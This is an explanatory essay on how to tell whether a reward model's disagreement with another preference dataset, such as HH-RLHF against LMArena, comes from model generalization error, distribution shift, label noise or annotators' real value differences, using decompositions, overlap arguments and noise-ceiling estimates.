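# Telling distribution shift from value disagreement between preference datasets

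## What it means for a preference model to disagree with another dataset

A preference dataset is a collection of items, each made up of a prompt to an AI system and two or more candidate responses. Each item has a label recording which response a person, called an annotator, preferred. Chatbot developers use these datasets to train a preference model (or reward model), which gives higher scores to the kinds of responses people tend to choose. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common check on a preference model is to run it on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The model usually contradicts a good share of the labels in that dataset, and whoever ran the check then has to work out why.

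HH-RLHF and LMArena make a good test case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected HH-RLHF from conversations between paid crowdworkers and models at the AI company Anthropic, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that HH-RLHF annotators tend to favor refusing violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users tend to vote against refusals.

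Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbor's locked mailbox, and one response refuses while the other explains how. A model trained on HH-RLHF scores the refusal higher, but the LMArena voter chose the explanation. The test counts this as an error whether or not the model correctly predicted what Anthropic's crowdworkers would choose, which is what it was trained to do. If those crowdworkers, working under Anthropic's instructions, would have chosen the refusal, the model's prediction was correct and only the labels differ. If they would have chosen the explanation, the model made a generalization error.

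From here on, the source dataset is the one the model was trained on, and the target dataset is the one that supplies the test labels.

### How a preference dataset comes about

Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Someone writes a prompt p, one or more models generate the candidate responses r_A and r_B, and someone judges the responses to produce the label y. Two datasets can differ at any of these steps.

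Four more datasets come up often in this literature. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, which was designed to record disagreement across cultures. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment, which has a similar aim. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent release in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators to grade responses.

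| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' requests for help, or their attempts to provoke harm | Two, mostly from Anthropic models of one size | The worker's pick of the more helpful (or more harmful) response |
| LMArena | Anything a visitor types | Two, from unnamed models | The visitor's vote, with no grading rubric |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants' own prompts, many on values or controversies | Up to four at first, from a pool of 21 models | The participant's score from 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what is good |
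| Community Alignment | Prompts from annotators in five countries | Four, from one model with a request for diverse values | The annotator's favorite |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Real user prompts, minus unsafe ones | Two, from a pool of 17 models | Three to five screened annotators with written guidelines |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 instructions from six public datasets | Four, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4's scores on four aspects of quality |

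The first two factors determine what a dataset can record before anyone labels it. NVIDIA filtered out unsafe prompts, so HelpSteer3-Preference contains little evidence about whether people want dangerous requests refused. The choice of responses matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model only writes secular replies, the labels can't record this difference. With ordinary sampling, a set of four responses included one that leaned toward traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over models. When the researchers asked the models for four responses with diverse values, that rose to 60%.

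The third factor, where people usually look for disagreement, includes who judges, what they have to judge, and how the dataset's makers combine several judgments into one label. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) thought it too hard to hold so many users to one grading rubric, so they ask only which answer is better. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

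### From choices to scores

Most preference models turn choices into scores with a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the refusal in the mailbox example scores 1.5 and the instructions score 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks the refusal. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, so if 73 out of 100 annotators chose the refusal, a gap of 1 fits best. That gap could describe a hundred people who all lean mildly toward refusing, or 73 who are certain of it and 27 who are certain of the opposite, and the formula doesn't distinguish between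 the two groups.

The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of target items on which the model gives the higher score to the response the label favors. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores the size of the score gap, so a near tie that goes the wrong way counts as much as a confident error. The highest achievable accuracy is also below 100%. A model that predicts the 73–27 split exactly will still contradict 27 of every 100 labels, and people also disagree with each other (Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time).

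Accuracy can also fall below 50%. Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF in two halves, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and found that a model trained mainly to judge one quality did "much worse than chance" on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score near 50%, so one that does much worse must have learned a rule that the other labels reverse. For example, "refuse when in doubt" does well on the harmlessness half and badly on the helpfulness half. Yet Anthropic recruited the workers for both halves in the same way, and often invited red-teamers, the workers trying to provoke harm, to switch to the helpfulness task. So accuracy far below chance doesn't prove that two groups of people hold opposite values, because it can also result from asking workers a different question.

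### Shift, error and disagreement

Statisticians call the inputs to a prediction, here the prompt and its responses, the covariates, X. The label is Y. Covariate shift is a change in X alone: the target has different prompts or responses, but the odds of each choice for any given item stay the same. Concept shift is a change in those odds. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the formal condition, with S for source and T for target:

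P_T(Y | X = x) ≠ P_S(Y | X = x) for some x

The definition leaves the cause open.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, count both covariate shift and concept shift as distribution shift and expect real cases to mix them. One of their examples is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found hard to classify, which would be covariate shift. Or people with the same demographics may have different odds of having a job there, which would be concept shift. The second case is formally the same as HH-RLHF annotators and LMArena users choosing differently on the same item, even though it doesn't involve a disagreement about values.

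So the popular contrast between "distribution shift" and "value disagreement" doesn't work as stated, because a value disagreement is one kind of distribution shift. What people usually want to know is whether the model is wrong or the labels are different. That contrast is a real one, and simple algebra expresses it. For one item, let m be the model's predicted probability that an annotator picks the refusal. Let s be the share of source annotators who would pick it under the source instructions, and t the share of target annotators who would pick it under theirs. Then

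m − t = (m − s) + (s − t)

The term (m − s) is generalization error and the term (s − t) is concept shift. Suppose m is 0.90 and t is 0.20, a gap of 0.70. If s is 0.90, the whole gap is a difference in labels. If s is 0.20, the whole gap is the model's error. If s is 0.60, 0.30 of the gap is the model's error and 0.40 is a difference in labels. Covariate shift has no separate term, but it matters because m is most likely to differ from s on unfamiliar items.

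But s is normally unknown, since nobody showed the target's items to the source annotators. Cai and colleagues point out that, in general, one can compare outcomes only for values of X that appear in both datasets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two sets of inputs do not match.

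### What can cause a mismatch

Five different things can put a preference model at odds with a target label.

- The model has generalized badly. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes preference models that looked successful on their own dataset and failed to transfer to others. A change in the training method improved the transfer, which suggests that at least part of the trouble lay with the models. Coverage matters as well. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on HH-RLHF did worse on UltraFeedback than models trained on votes from Reddit, and traces this partly to how weakly the HH-RLHF comparisons connect to the ones in the test.
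- The label is noise. Annotators misclick, get tired, skim, or have no opinion and pick something anyway.
- The instructions or the interface differ. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic project, the company told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers over evasive ones. Its researchers suspect that this lowered the scores of their earlier chatbot. LMArena offers four buttons, including "tie" and "both are bad," where PRISM has a slider.
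- The annotators read the criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Psychologists who study measurement call this non-invariance.
- The annotators want different things. They read the item and the criterion the same way and still choose differently, and they would do so again next week. The groups might differ by country or religion, or only by date: *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports rising standards in people's judgments of language models, using LMArena votes.

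Different instructions, different readings and different values all change the odds of a choice on the same item, so all three produce concept shift. Only the third is value disagreement, so showing that labels differ on the same items doesn't establish that the annotators' values differ.

### Three views of annotator disagreement

How people first explain a disagreement depends a good deal on what they think disagreement is. The oldest view treats it as noise. Early language technology dealt with tasks that seemed to have one right answer, so people took a second answer to be a mistake. Much of RLHF still makes this assumption, combining several annotators' judgments of each item by majority vote or averaging. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA are stricter. They keep the three annotations that agree most with each other, and drop the item if even those three are far apart, on the grounds that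 it was too subjective or that someone missed something. This filtering is sensible if one response is clearly better and the mistakes are independent, but it also removes from the published data many of the items on which people with different values would have disagreed.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, are among the researchers who treat disagreement as signal. They use the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences in judgment, as opposed to mistakes, and they want dataset makers to preserve it as a good in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). The best evidence for this view comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined the individual annotations behind two datasets. Annotators diverged on over 30% of the items, mostly because the prompt was vague or because they had different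 tastes in things like length and format. Standard preference models predicted a clear winner on those items anyway. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM in the same spirit. The view's weakness is that variation is hard to tell from error in practice, as Xu and colleagues admit. "Signal" also covers more than values, since it includes tastes, such as a preference for short answers, that are far from moral convictions.

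Ghafouri and colleagues say that before asking whether to average preferences or preserve them, one has to show that the responses are preferences at all, which they think both camps have failed to do. They borrow this idea from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people asked about the same political issue months apart gave close to random answers. On their account, the ordinary RLHF picture holds when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, have stable attitudes and use an interface that doesn't distort them. When these conditions fail, they argue, a richer statistical model with separate terms for each annotator and item isn't enough, because different failures need different remedies. If two groups have different values, it may make sense to give them different chatbots, but if they merely read "helpful" differently, someone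 should fix the question. This view seems right, and it fits the list of causes best. Acting on it also takes the most work, since it calls for repeated items, varied wordings and sometimes interviews.

### What is at stake in mixing and benchmarking

Developers routinely pool several preference datasets to train one model, and Movva and colleagues warn that this can give it contradictory signals. Suppose 95% of one crowd and 5% of the other would pick the refusal in the mailbox example. If their labels are pooled in equal numbers, the refusal wins half the time, so the best-fitting gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is 0. The model then has no preference between the two responses, although each crowd has a strong one. Pooling works when the prompt reveals which rule applies. Bai and colleagues trained on both halves of HH-RLHF together and got models that favored help on ordinary requests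 and polite refusal on harmful ones.

Mixing datasets in training can also make the test harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues trained one model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labeled datasets. On test items from those three datasets, the additions raised accuracy by 4.3, 5.3 and 7.2 points. On a fourth dataset, which neither model had trained on, they raised it by 0.1 points. The accuracies are consistent with two explanations: the extra data may have taught the model about new kinds of items, or about the habits of three particular groups of annotators.

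Using one dataset as a benchmark for another raises the same problem, and the stakes are higher. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for such models. It scored 8.9%. A model that had learned nothing about safety would score about 25% by guessing, so this one had probably learned preferences from LMArena voters that are the opposite of those the test rewards. LMArena is also used as a benchmark for chatbots. When the same researchers reversed the votes that most clearly rewarded unsafe answers and recomputed the ratings, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, which is enough to turn an even match into one that the higher-rated chatbot wins about 57% of the time.

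An engineer who mistook that 8.9% for poor generalization might collect more LMArena votes. The new model would predict LMArena voters better but be no safer. A team could just as easily make the opposite mistake, attributing every failed test to differing values and releasing a model that mispredicts its own annotators' preferences.

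## What the labels alone can and cannot reveal about the cause

A preference model's 65% score on a target dataset reflects both the model's generalization error and differences between the datasets' labels. Some algebra shows how much the score leaves undetermined and what further data would resolve the ambiguity.

### How errors and label differences combine

For an item with two responses, let f be the response the model scores higher, y_A the one a source annotator would choose under the source instructions, and y_B the one the target label favors. Since there are only two responses, the model contradicts the target label when it mispredicts the source annotator or when y_A and y_B differ, but not when both happen, because the two mismatches cancel out. Suppose an HH-RLHF worker would have picked the refusal in the mailbox example, but the model scores the explanation higher and the LMArena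 voter also picked the explanation. The model's choice then counts as correct, even though it was wrong about the people whose labels it learned from.

Adding the rate of model error to the rate of label difference counts every such item twice, when it shouldn't count at all. So the correct total is

Pr(f ≠ y_B) = Pr(f ≠ y_A) + Pr(y_A ≠ y_B) − 2 · Pr(f ≠ y_A and y_A ≠ y_B)

Usually only the left side is available. All of these mixtures produce a target error of 35%:

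| Model error | Label difference | Both on the same item | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 0% | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| 45% | 40% | 25% | 35% |

A model that predicts its own annotators perfectly gets the same score on the target labels as one that predicts its own annotators barely better than chance. In the bottom row, 25 of the model's 65 points of accuracy come from cases where it mispredicted its own annotators but happened to match the target labels.

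Testing the model on held-out source items only loosely bounds how often the source and target labels would differ on the same items. Suppose the model disagrees with 35% of the target's labels, its error on held-out source items is 30%, and (optimistically) its error would be the same on the target's items. The label difference could still be anything from 5% to 65%. Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how often the model errs on items where the labels differ. If errors and label differences are independent, the label difference is 12.5%. But they probably aren't, since a close call is both harder to predict and more likely to divide people. If the model errs on 40% of the items where the labels differ and on 27% of the rest, the same test results imply a label difference of about 25%.

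The identity also means that a better model can get a worse score. If the labels differ on 60% of items, a model that predicts the source annotators perfectly scores 40%, below the 50% from random guessing.

Comparing two models on the same target removes some of the ambiguity, because the label difference is the same for both. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a larger student model learned from a smaller teacher trained on HelpSteer3 labels. The student beat the teacher by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback but scored 2.61 points lower on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A difference between the two crowds' labels can't explain that shortfall by itself. The student may have been worse at predicting HelpSteer3's annotators, or it may only have made fewer of the mistakes that happen to match Anthropic's labels. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the prompts, response styles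 and labeling policies all change together between datasets.

### Splitting the drop in performance

Testing a model on both datasets also shows how much worse it does on the target. Cai and colleagues split this drop into parts due to different inputs and a part due to different labels. Call the source P and the target Q. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the model's average error according to source labels, and R_Q(x) its average error according to target labels.

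Since only inputs found in both datasets allow a comparison, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, using p(x) and q(x) for how common an input is in the source and in the target:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input gets a lot of weight if it is common in both datasets and very little if it is rare in either. The decomposition then goes from source to target in three steps:

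1. Keep the source labels and change the inputs from the source mix to the shared mix: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]. This is large if the target has more of the items that the model already found hard in the source.
2. Keep the shared mix and change the labels: E_S[R_Q − R_P]. This is the part due to concept shift.
3. Keep the target labels and change the inputs from the shared mix to the target mix: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]. This is large if the model does badly on items that were rare or missing in the source.

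The intermediate values cancel, so the steps add up exactly to the drop. Since nobody can sample from S directly, one trains a classifier to predict which dataset each input came from and gives the most weight to the inputs whose source it can't predict.

The decomposition can point to a remedy that needs no new data. Cai and colleagues trained one employment model only on people aged 25 or under, and the decomposition attributed most of its losses to unfamiliar inputs. Training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. Another training set covered all ages but included too many young people. With that set, more of the loss came from familiar but hard cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

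An invented example with preference data shows how the arithmetic works. Prompts are either ordinary or risky:

| Prompts | Share of source | Share of target | Error by source labels | Error by target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Risky | 10% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The model's error is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22% on the source and 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 47.5% on the target, so accuracy drops by 25.5 points. In the shared mix, ordinary prompts get a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.321 and risky ones 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.083. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 79% ordinary and 21% risky. Moving from the source mix to this one adds 2.1 points of error, changing the labels adds 10.1, and moving to the target mix adds 13.2 (the total is 25.5 before rounding). Concept shift, the change in labels, accounts for about 40% of the drop.

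### Why the answer depends on the mix of prompts

Other researchers divide the same kind of drop differently. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, change the inputs all the way to the target mix before they change the labels. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, compare real survey respondents with ones simulated by language models. The simpler of their two formulas changes the responses first, while the mix is still that of the source. Applied to the invented example, the three approaches give three answers:

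| Where the labels change | Ordinary / risky | Due to concept shift | Due to different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source mix (Tigre and Souto) | 90 / 10 | 7.5 points | 18.0 points |
| Shared mix (Cai and colleagues) | 79 / 21 | 10.1 points | 15.4 points |
| Target mix (Singh and colleagues) | 50 / 50 | 17.5 points | 8.0 points |

All three results are calculated correctly, but they differ because changing the labels adds 5 points of error on ordinary prompts and 30 on risky ones. The average increase therefore depends on the share of prompts that are risky. If changing the labels added the same amount of error on both kinds of prompt, the three approaches would give the same result.

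The three figures also measure different things. The 17.5 is how much lower the model's error on the target would be if target annotators chose as source annotators do. The 7.5 is how much its error would rise if target annotators relabeled the source's prompts. The 10.1 applies only to prompts that both datasets cover fairly well, but in a mix that neither dataset has.

The shared mix can also be defined in more than one way. Cai and colleagues list alternatives and report that, in practice, their conclusions didn't depend much on which they used. Weighting each prompt type by the smaller of its two shares gives 9.2 points here, close to the 10.1 above. But another rule they mention, which drops inputs much rarer in one dataset than in the other, gives either 5 or 12.5 points, depending on whether the cutoff excludes the risky prompts. So it seems better to report the 5 and the 30 separately,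 along with the number of items each is based on. In a source test set of 1,000 items, the 40% error on risky prompts would be based on only 100 of them.

These are also changes in the model's error, and the labels themselves may differ far more. By the disagreement identity, if the model's error rates on risky prompts are 40% and 70%, the two sets of labels could differ on anywhere from 30% to 90% of those prompts. A model that guesses at random has an error of 50% whatever the labels are, so the decomposition would show no concept shift even if two crowds disagreed on every label.

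### Finding where the shift occurs

The prompts in the example were already sorted into ordinary and risky. In a real dataset, nobody knows beforehand which prompts matter, and a big change in a small group can disappear in the average. Singh and colleagues built a method called SHIFT to search for such groups. The user first sets the smallest group and the smallest performance drop worth detecting. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the group where performance seems to fall most, and the rest to test whether the drop is real. It runs this test separately for covariate shift and for concept shift (which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift). If either test finds a drop, SHIFT then checks whether a change in just a few variables could explain it.

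In one simulation, the labeling rule changed for only 7.8% of cases, and overall accuracy fell by half a point. SHIFT detected this concept shift in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests, but still missed it almost half the time.

Singh and colleagues' test on text is the closest to what someone with preference data would do. They took a classifier of toxic online comments and compared its accuracy on comments that mention women with its accuracy on the rest. The average drop was only 1.3 points, but SHIFT found a group, making up at least 5% of comments, in which covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. It found no evidence of concept shift (p = 0.83). The researchers read through the group with GPT-4o's help and saw more discussion of politics, race and identity.

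The same procedure could run on numerical representations of prompts and responses. But to separate the two kinds of shift, SHIFT has to estimate how well the model would do on target items if they were labeled the way the source dataset labels its own. That estimate is a guess for prompts the source dataset hardly covers, and these are often the prompts in dispute.

### Why concept shift need not be a difference in values

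Even a large, real concept shift might have little to do with values. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists other possible causes, including measurement error, outcomes defined differently in the two places, and missing variables.

Cai and colleagues deliberately created a case of the last kind by leaving education out of the data for their West Virginia employment model. The decomposition attributed much of the model's loss in Maryland to concept shift. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects their odds of having a job. Adding education raised the model's accuracy there from 61% to 70%, without any new training data from Maryland.

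Preference datasets also omit information that can affect the labels. If one dataset keeps the whole conversation and another keeps only the last message, the second dataset's annotators may have known that the person asking about the mailbox had lost the key to their own, while a model trained on that dataset gets only a request to open a mailbox. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies the annotator's state of mind at the time of judging as another omission. If such states vary independently and average out, they act as ordinary noise. But if one dataset was labeled mostly at the end of long shifts, the same people could produce different labels with no change in what they value. Differences in instructions and rating formats can also change the labels in this way.

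Differences in data processing can also look like a shift. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It was trained at an academic hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it was used at one that serves many poorer patients. SHIFT reported both covariate shift and concept shift, and one variable, the number of emergency visits, stood out in both. The two hospitals had extracted this variable from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected this, the covariate shift was no longer significant.

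The decomposition is also harder with text because exact inputs almost never recur. It has to use categories or learned features instead, so it counts any difference within a category as concept shift. In the invented example, the source's risky prompts might be crude provocations and the target's might be sincere questions. The error on "risky prompts" would then change between datasets even if both crowds agreed on every item. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem with satellite images when they tried a training method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The decomposition then attributed less of the loss to inputs and more to concept shift, though the images and labels were unchanged and the model did no better overall.

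### Overlap and confounding

If two datasets have no items in common, their labels can't contradict each other. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when the range of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both. Without shared items, any pattern of labels is consistent with pure covariate shift, because both crowds could be following a single rule that happens to favor refusals on every prompt in one dataset and explanations on every prompt in the other. Ruling this out requires assuming that similar items should get similar labels.

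How far one can rely on that assumption depends on overlap, meaning whether both groups judged comparable items. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures overlap with a coverage coefficient, which scales up the bound on a reward model's error on new data. For prompts, the coefficient is the square root of the average of (new share / labeled share)², taken over the labeled prompts. In the invented example, it is √(0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1), or about 1.7. It would be about 5 if only 1% of the labeled prompts were risky, and if none were, there would be no finite bound.

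Overlap in the prompts isn't enough to tell distribution shift from value disagreement if people choose their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference data as a problem in causal inference, like working out from medical records what a drug would have done for patients who never took it. The item a person sees corresponds to the drug, and their choice corresponds to the outcome. Predicting what people would choose on items they never saw requires unconfoundedness, meaning that no hidden trait affects both which items a person judges and what they prefer. It also requires that each kind of annotator have some chance of judging each kind of item.

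Letting people write their own prompts can break both conditions. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, doctors ask more specialized questions than other users, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more. A model trained on these votes can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the doctors' taste for jargon.

Labels alone can't show whether a disagreement between HH-RLHF and LMArena comes from different values or different aims. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote risky prompts to provoke harmful responses, whereas an LMArena visitor who types one may well want the answer. If the red-teamers favor refusals on such prompts and the visitors vote against them, the two groups might still agree given the same aim. Limiting the comparison to risky prompts doesn't fix this, because a person's reason for writing a prompt also affects which response they choose.

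Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters, using a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had added synthetic labels. These labels judge the helpfulness prompts for harmlessness and the harmlessness prompts for helpfulness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the prompt type matched the labeler's aim, from 50% (no connection) to 100% (as in the original). They trained each model on 30,000 examples, each marked with the aim behind the label. The plain model took the aim as an extra input. The "adversarial" model had a separate output for each aim, and a penalty in training if its internal features revealed which aim went with an item.

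| Training prompts that match the aim | Plain model, matched test items | Plain model, mismatched | Adversarial model, matched | Adversarial model, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

When the training data contains no mismatched examples, the adversarial model is right 68.4% of the time on the usual pairings and little better than chance on mismatched ones. An ordinary held-out test would show only the 68.4%. Including 10% mismatched examples in training recovers 5.4 points for the adversarial model but only 1 for the plain one, so better design helps only if there is some overlap. Real conditions are harder because the model isn't told what the user's aim was. The mismatched labels were also synthetic, so the figures are better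 evidence about how models learn than about what people would choose.

This failure affects the quantity that the disagreement identity depends on. An investigator who can't observe y_A on the target's items might use a model trained on the source to predict it. If the source annotators' aims were tied to their prompts, those predictions are least reliable on the prompts that distinguish the target from the source.

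Low overlap can also cause a large drop in accuracy with no concept shift. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labeled UltraFeedback items with a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, so the labeling rule never changed. A model trained on items where the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 was 67.8% accurate on new items of the same kind, but only 59.7% accurate on items where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The setting is realistic, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Someone who saw only the 8-point drop could easily have attributed it to annotators with different priorities.

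### When no single model fits both datasets

One might instead ask whether any single model could do well on both datasets. The best-known result on this comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of a model h on the source and the target. The distance d(S, T) measures how differently the two sets of inputs are distributed, as far as models of that type can detect. The last term is the joint error:

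λ = min over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

λ is the lowest combined error that any one model of the chosen type can reach on the source and target datasets. If λ is large, no such model does well on both, and we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good model for the target.

Conflicting labels set a lower bound on λ. If two groups of annotators judge the same items and differ on 30% of them, any model contradicts at least one group on each of those items, so its two error rates add up to at least 30%. No single model can score above 85% with both groups. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected label differences to be small in practice. Their main example was adapting a spam filter to a new user, and people largely agree on what spam is. They may not agree as much on preferences, so small label differences can't be assumed for preference datasets.

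The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because λ can be large even when no labels conflict. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example with inputs evenly spaced along a line. Even-numbered points belong to the target and are labeled 1, while odd-numbered points belong to the source and are labeled 0. Each allowed model picks a single cutoff and labels everything below it 1 and everything else 0. A cutoff at one end fits the target perfectly and a cutoff at the other end fits the source perfectly, but the best combined error is close to 100% because no single cutoff can follow the alternating labels.

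A small λ doesn't prove agreement either. A large language model can usually identify which dataset a prompt came from by its style, so it could learn to favor refusals on HH-RLHF's prompts and explanations on LMArena's. It would then fit both datasets even if the two crowds disagreed completely. A team can train one model on the pooled data and check its error on held-out items from each dataset, but neither low nor high error establishes whether the annotators agree.

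*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that λ is usually intractable to compute, and replaces it with the distance between the two labeling rules. For preference data, that distance is the average difference between s and t, the shares of source and target annotators who would pick a given response. This measure is better here because it doesn't depend on the type of model. But calculating it requires both groups' choices on the same items, which normally means paying people to relabel them.

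## How much of the disagreement is noise

Two groups with identical preferences will still label the same items somewhat differently. Two LMArena visitors often vote differently on the same pair of answers, and one visitor may change their vote when shown the pair again. So before attributing a mismatch between datasets to the model or to people's values, an investigator needs to know how much labels disagree within each dataset.

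### The noise ceiling

Suppose a share p of a group would pick response A on some item. Two members chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A model is most accurate when it predicts the more popular response, but it is then wrong about everyone in the minority.

| How the group splits | Two members disagree | Best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90–10 | 18% | 10% |
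| 73–27 | 39% | 27% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |

If a share e of annotators choose the minority label on an item, two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability e × 2(1 − e). Since e is at most one half, 2(1 − e) is between 1 and 2, so e is between half the disagreement rate and all of it. The same bounds hold when averaged over items, so if two annotators disagree on a share d of items, the best possible model mispredicts between d/2 and d of individual labels.

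With 73% agreement, d is 27%, and the noise ceiling is between 73% and 86.5%. It is 73% if just over half the items split 50–50 and the rest are unanimous. The highest possible ceiling is 83.9%, slightly below that upper limit, and occurs when every item splits 84–16.

If a preference model scores 65% on a target dataset whose annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, noise accounts for 16 to 27 of the model's 35 points of error. The other 8 to 19 points come from bad generalization and real differences between the two groups of annotators.

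The agreement rate between annotators, which people often treat as the ceiling on a model's accuracy, is lower than the real ceiling. When two annotators disagree, either one may hold the minority view, but a model can predict the majority choice every time. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay grades: agreement between two human raters understates the best score a model could get, and the noisier the raters, the larger the gap. A preference model that exceeds human agreement may therefore still have room to improve.

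Ceilings also vary a lot between datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among its annotators and compares this with a range of 60–75%. The ceiling is between 80% and 89% at 80% agreement, and between 60% and 72% at 60% agreement. A model with 72% accuracy could therefore be at the ceiling on a dataset with 60% agreement but at least 8 points below it on one with 80%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in 14 replicated studies. Where human coders agreed well with each other (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), all but one of the language models agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. Where agreement between the humans was only 0.28, the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44.

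The ceiling also depends on how the dataset's makers combine votes, so the same annotators can produce a more or less noisy dataset. On an item that splits 73–27, the best model's predictions differ from 27% of single votes, but only 18% of three-vote majorities and 13% of five-vote majorities.

Estimating the ceiling from a few votes per item is risky. If five people vote by flipping coins, the majority will average 69% of the votes, so an analyst who takes the observed split at face value will see a preference where none exists. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs, the five raters sided with their panel's majority 74.1% of the time, but counting each rater's own vote toward that majority inflates the figure. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates the ceiling twice, as psychologists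 often do. It gets an upper bound by including each person's own answers in the average that predicts them, and a lower bound by leaving them out.

The choice of estimator can change the conclusion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses a ratio that equals 1 when a classifier has reached its ceiling. For the same error rate, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator. Average disagreement between pairs of annotators is a safer starting point because it is an unbiased estimate of 2p(1 − p), even with only two votes per item.

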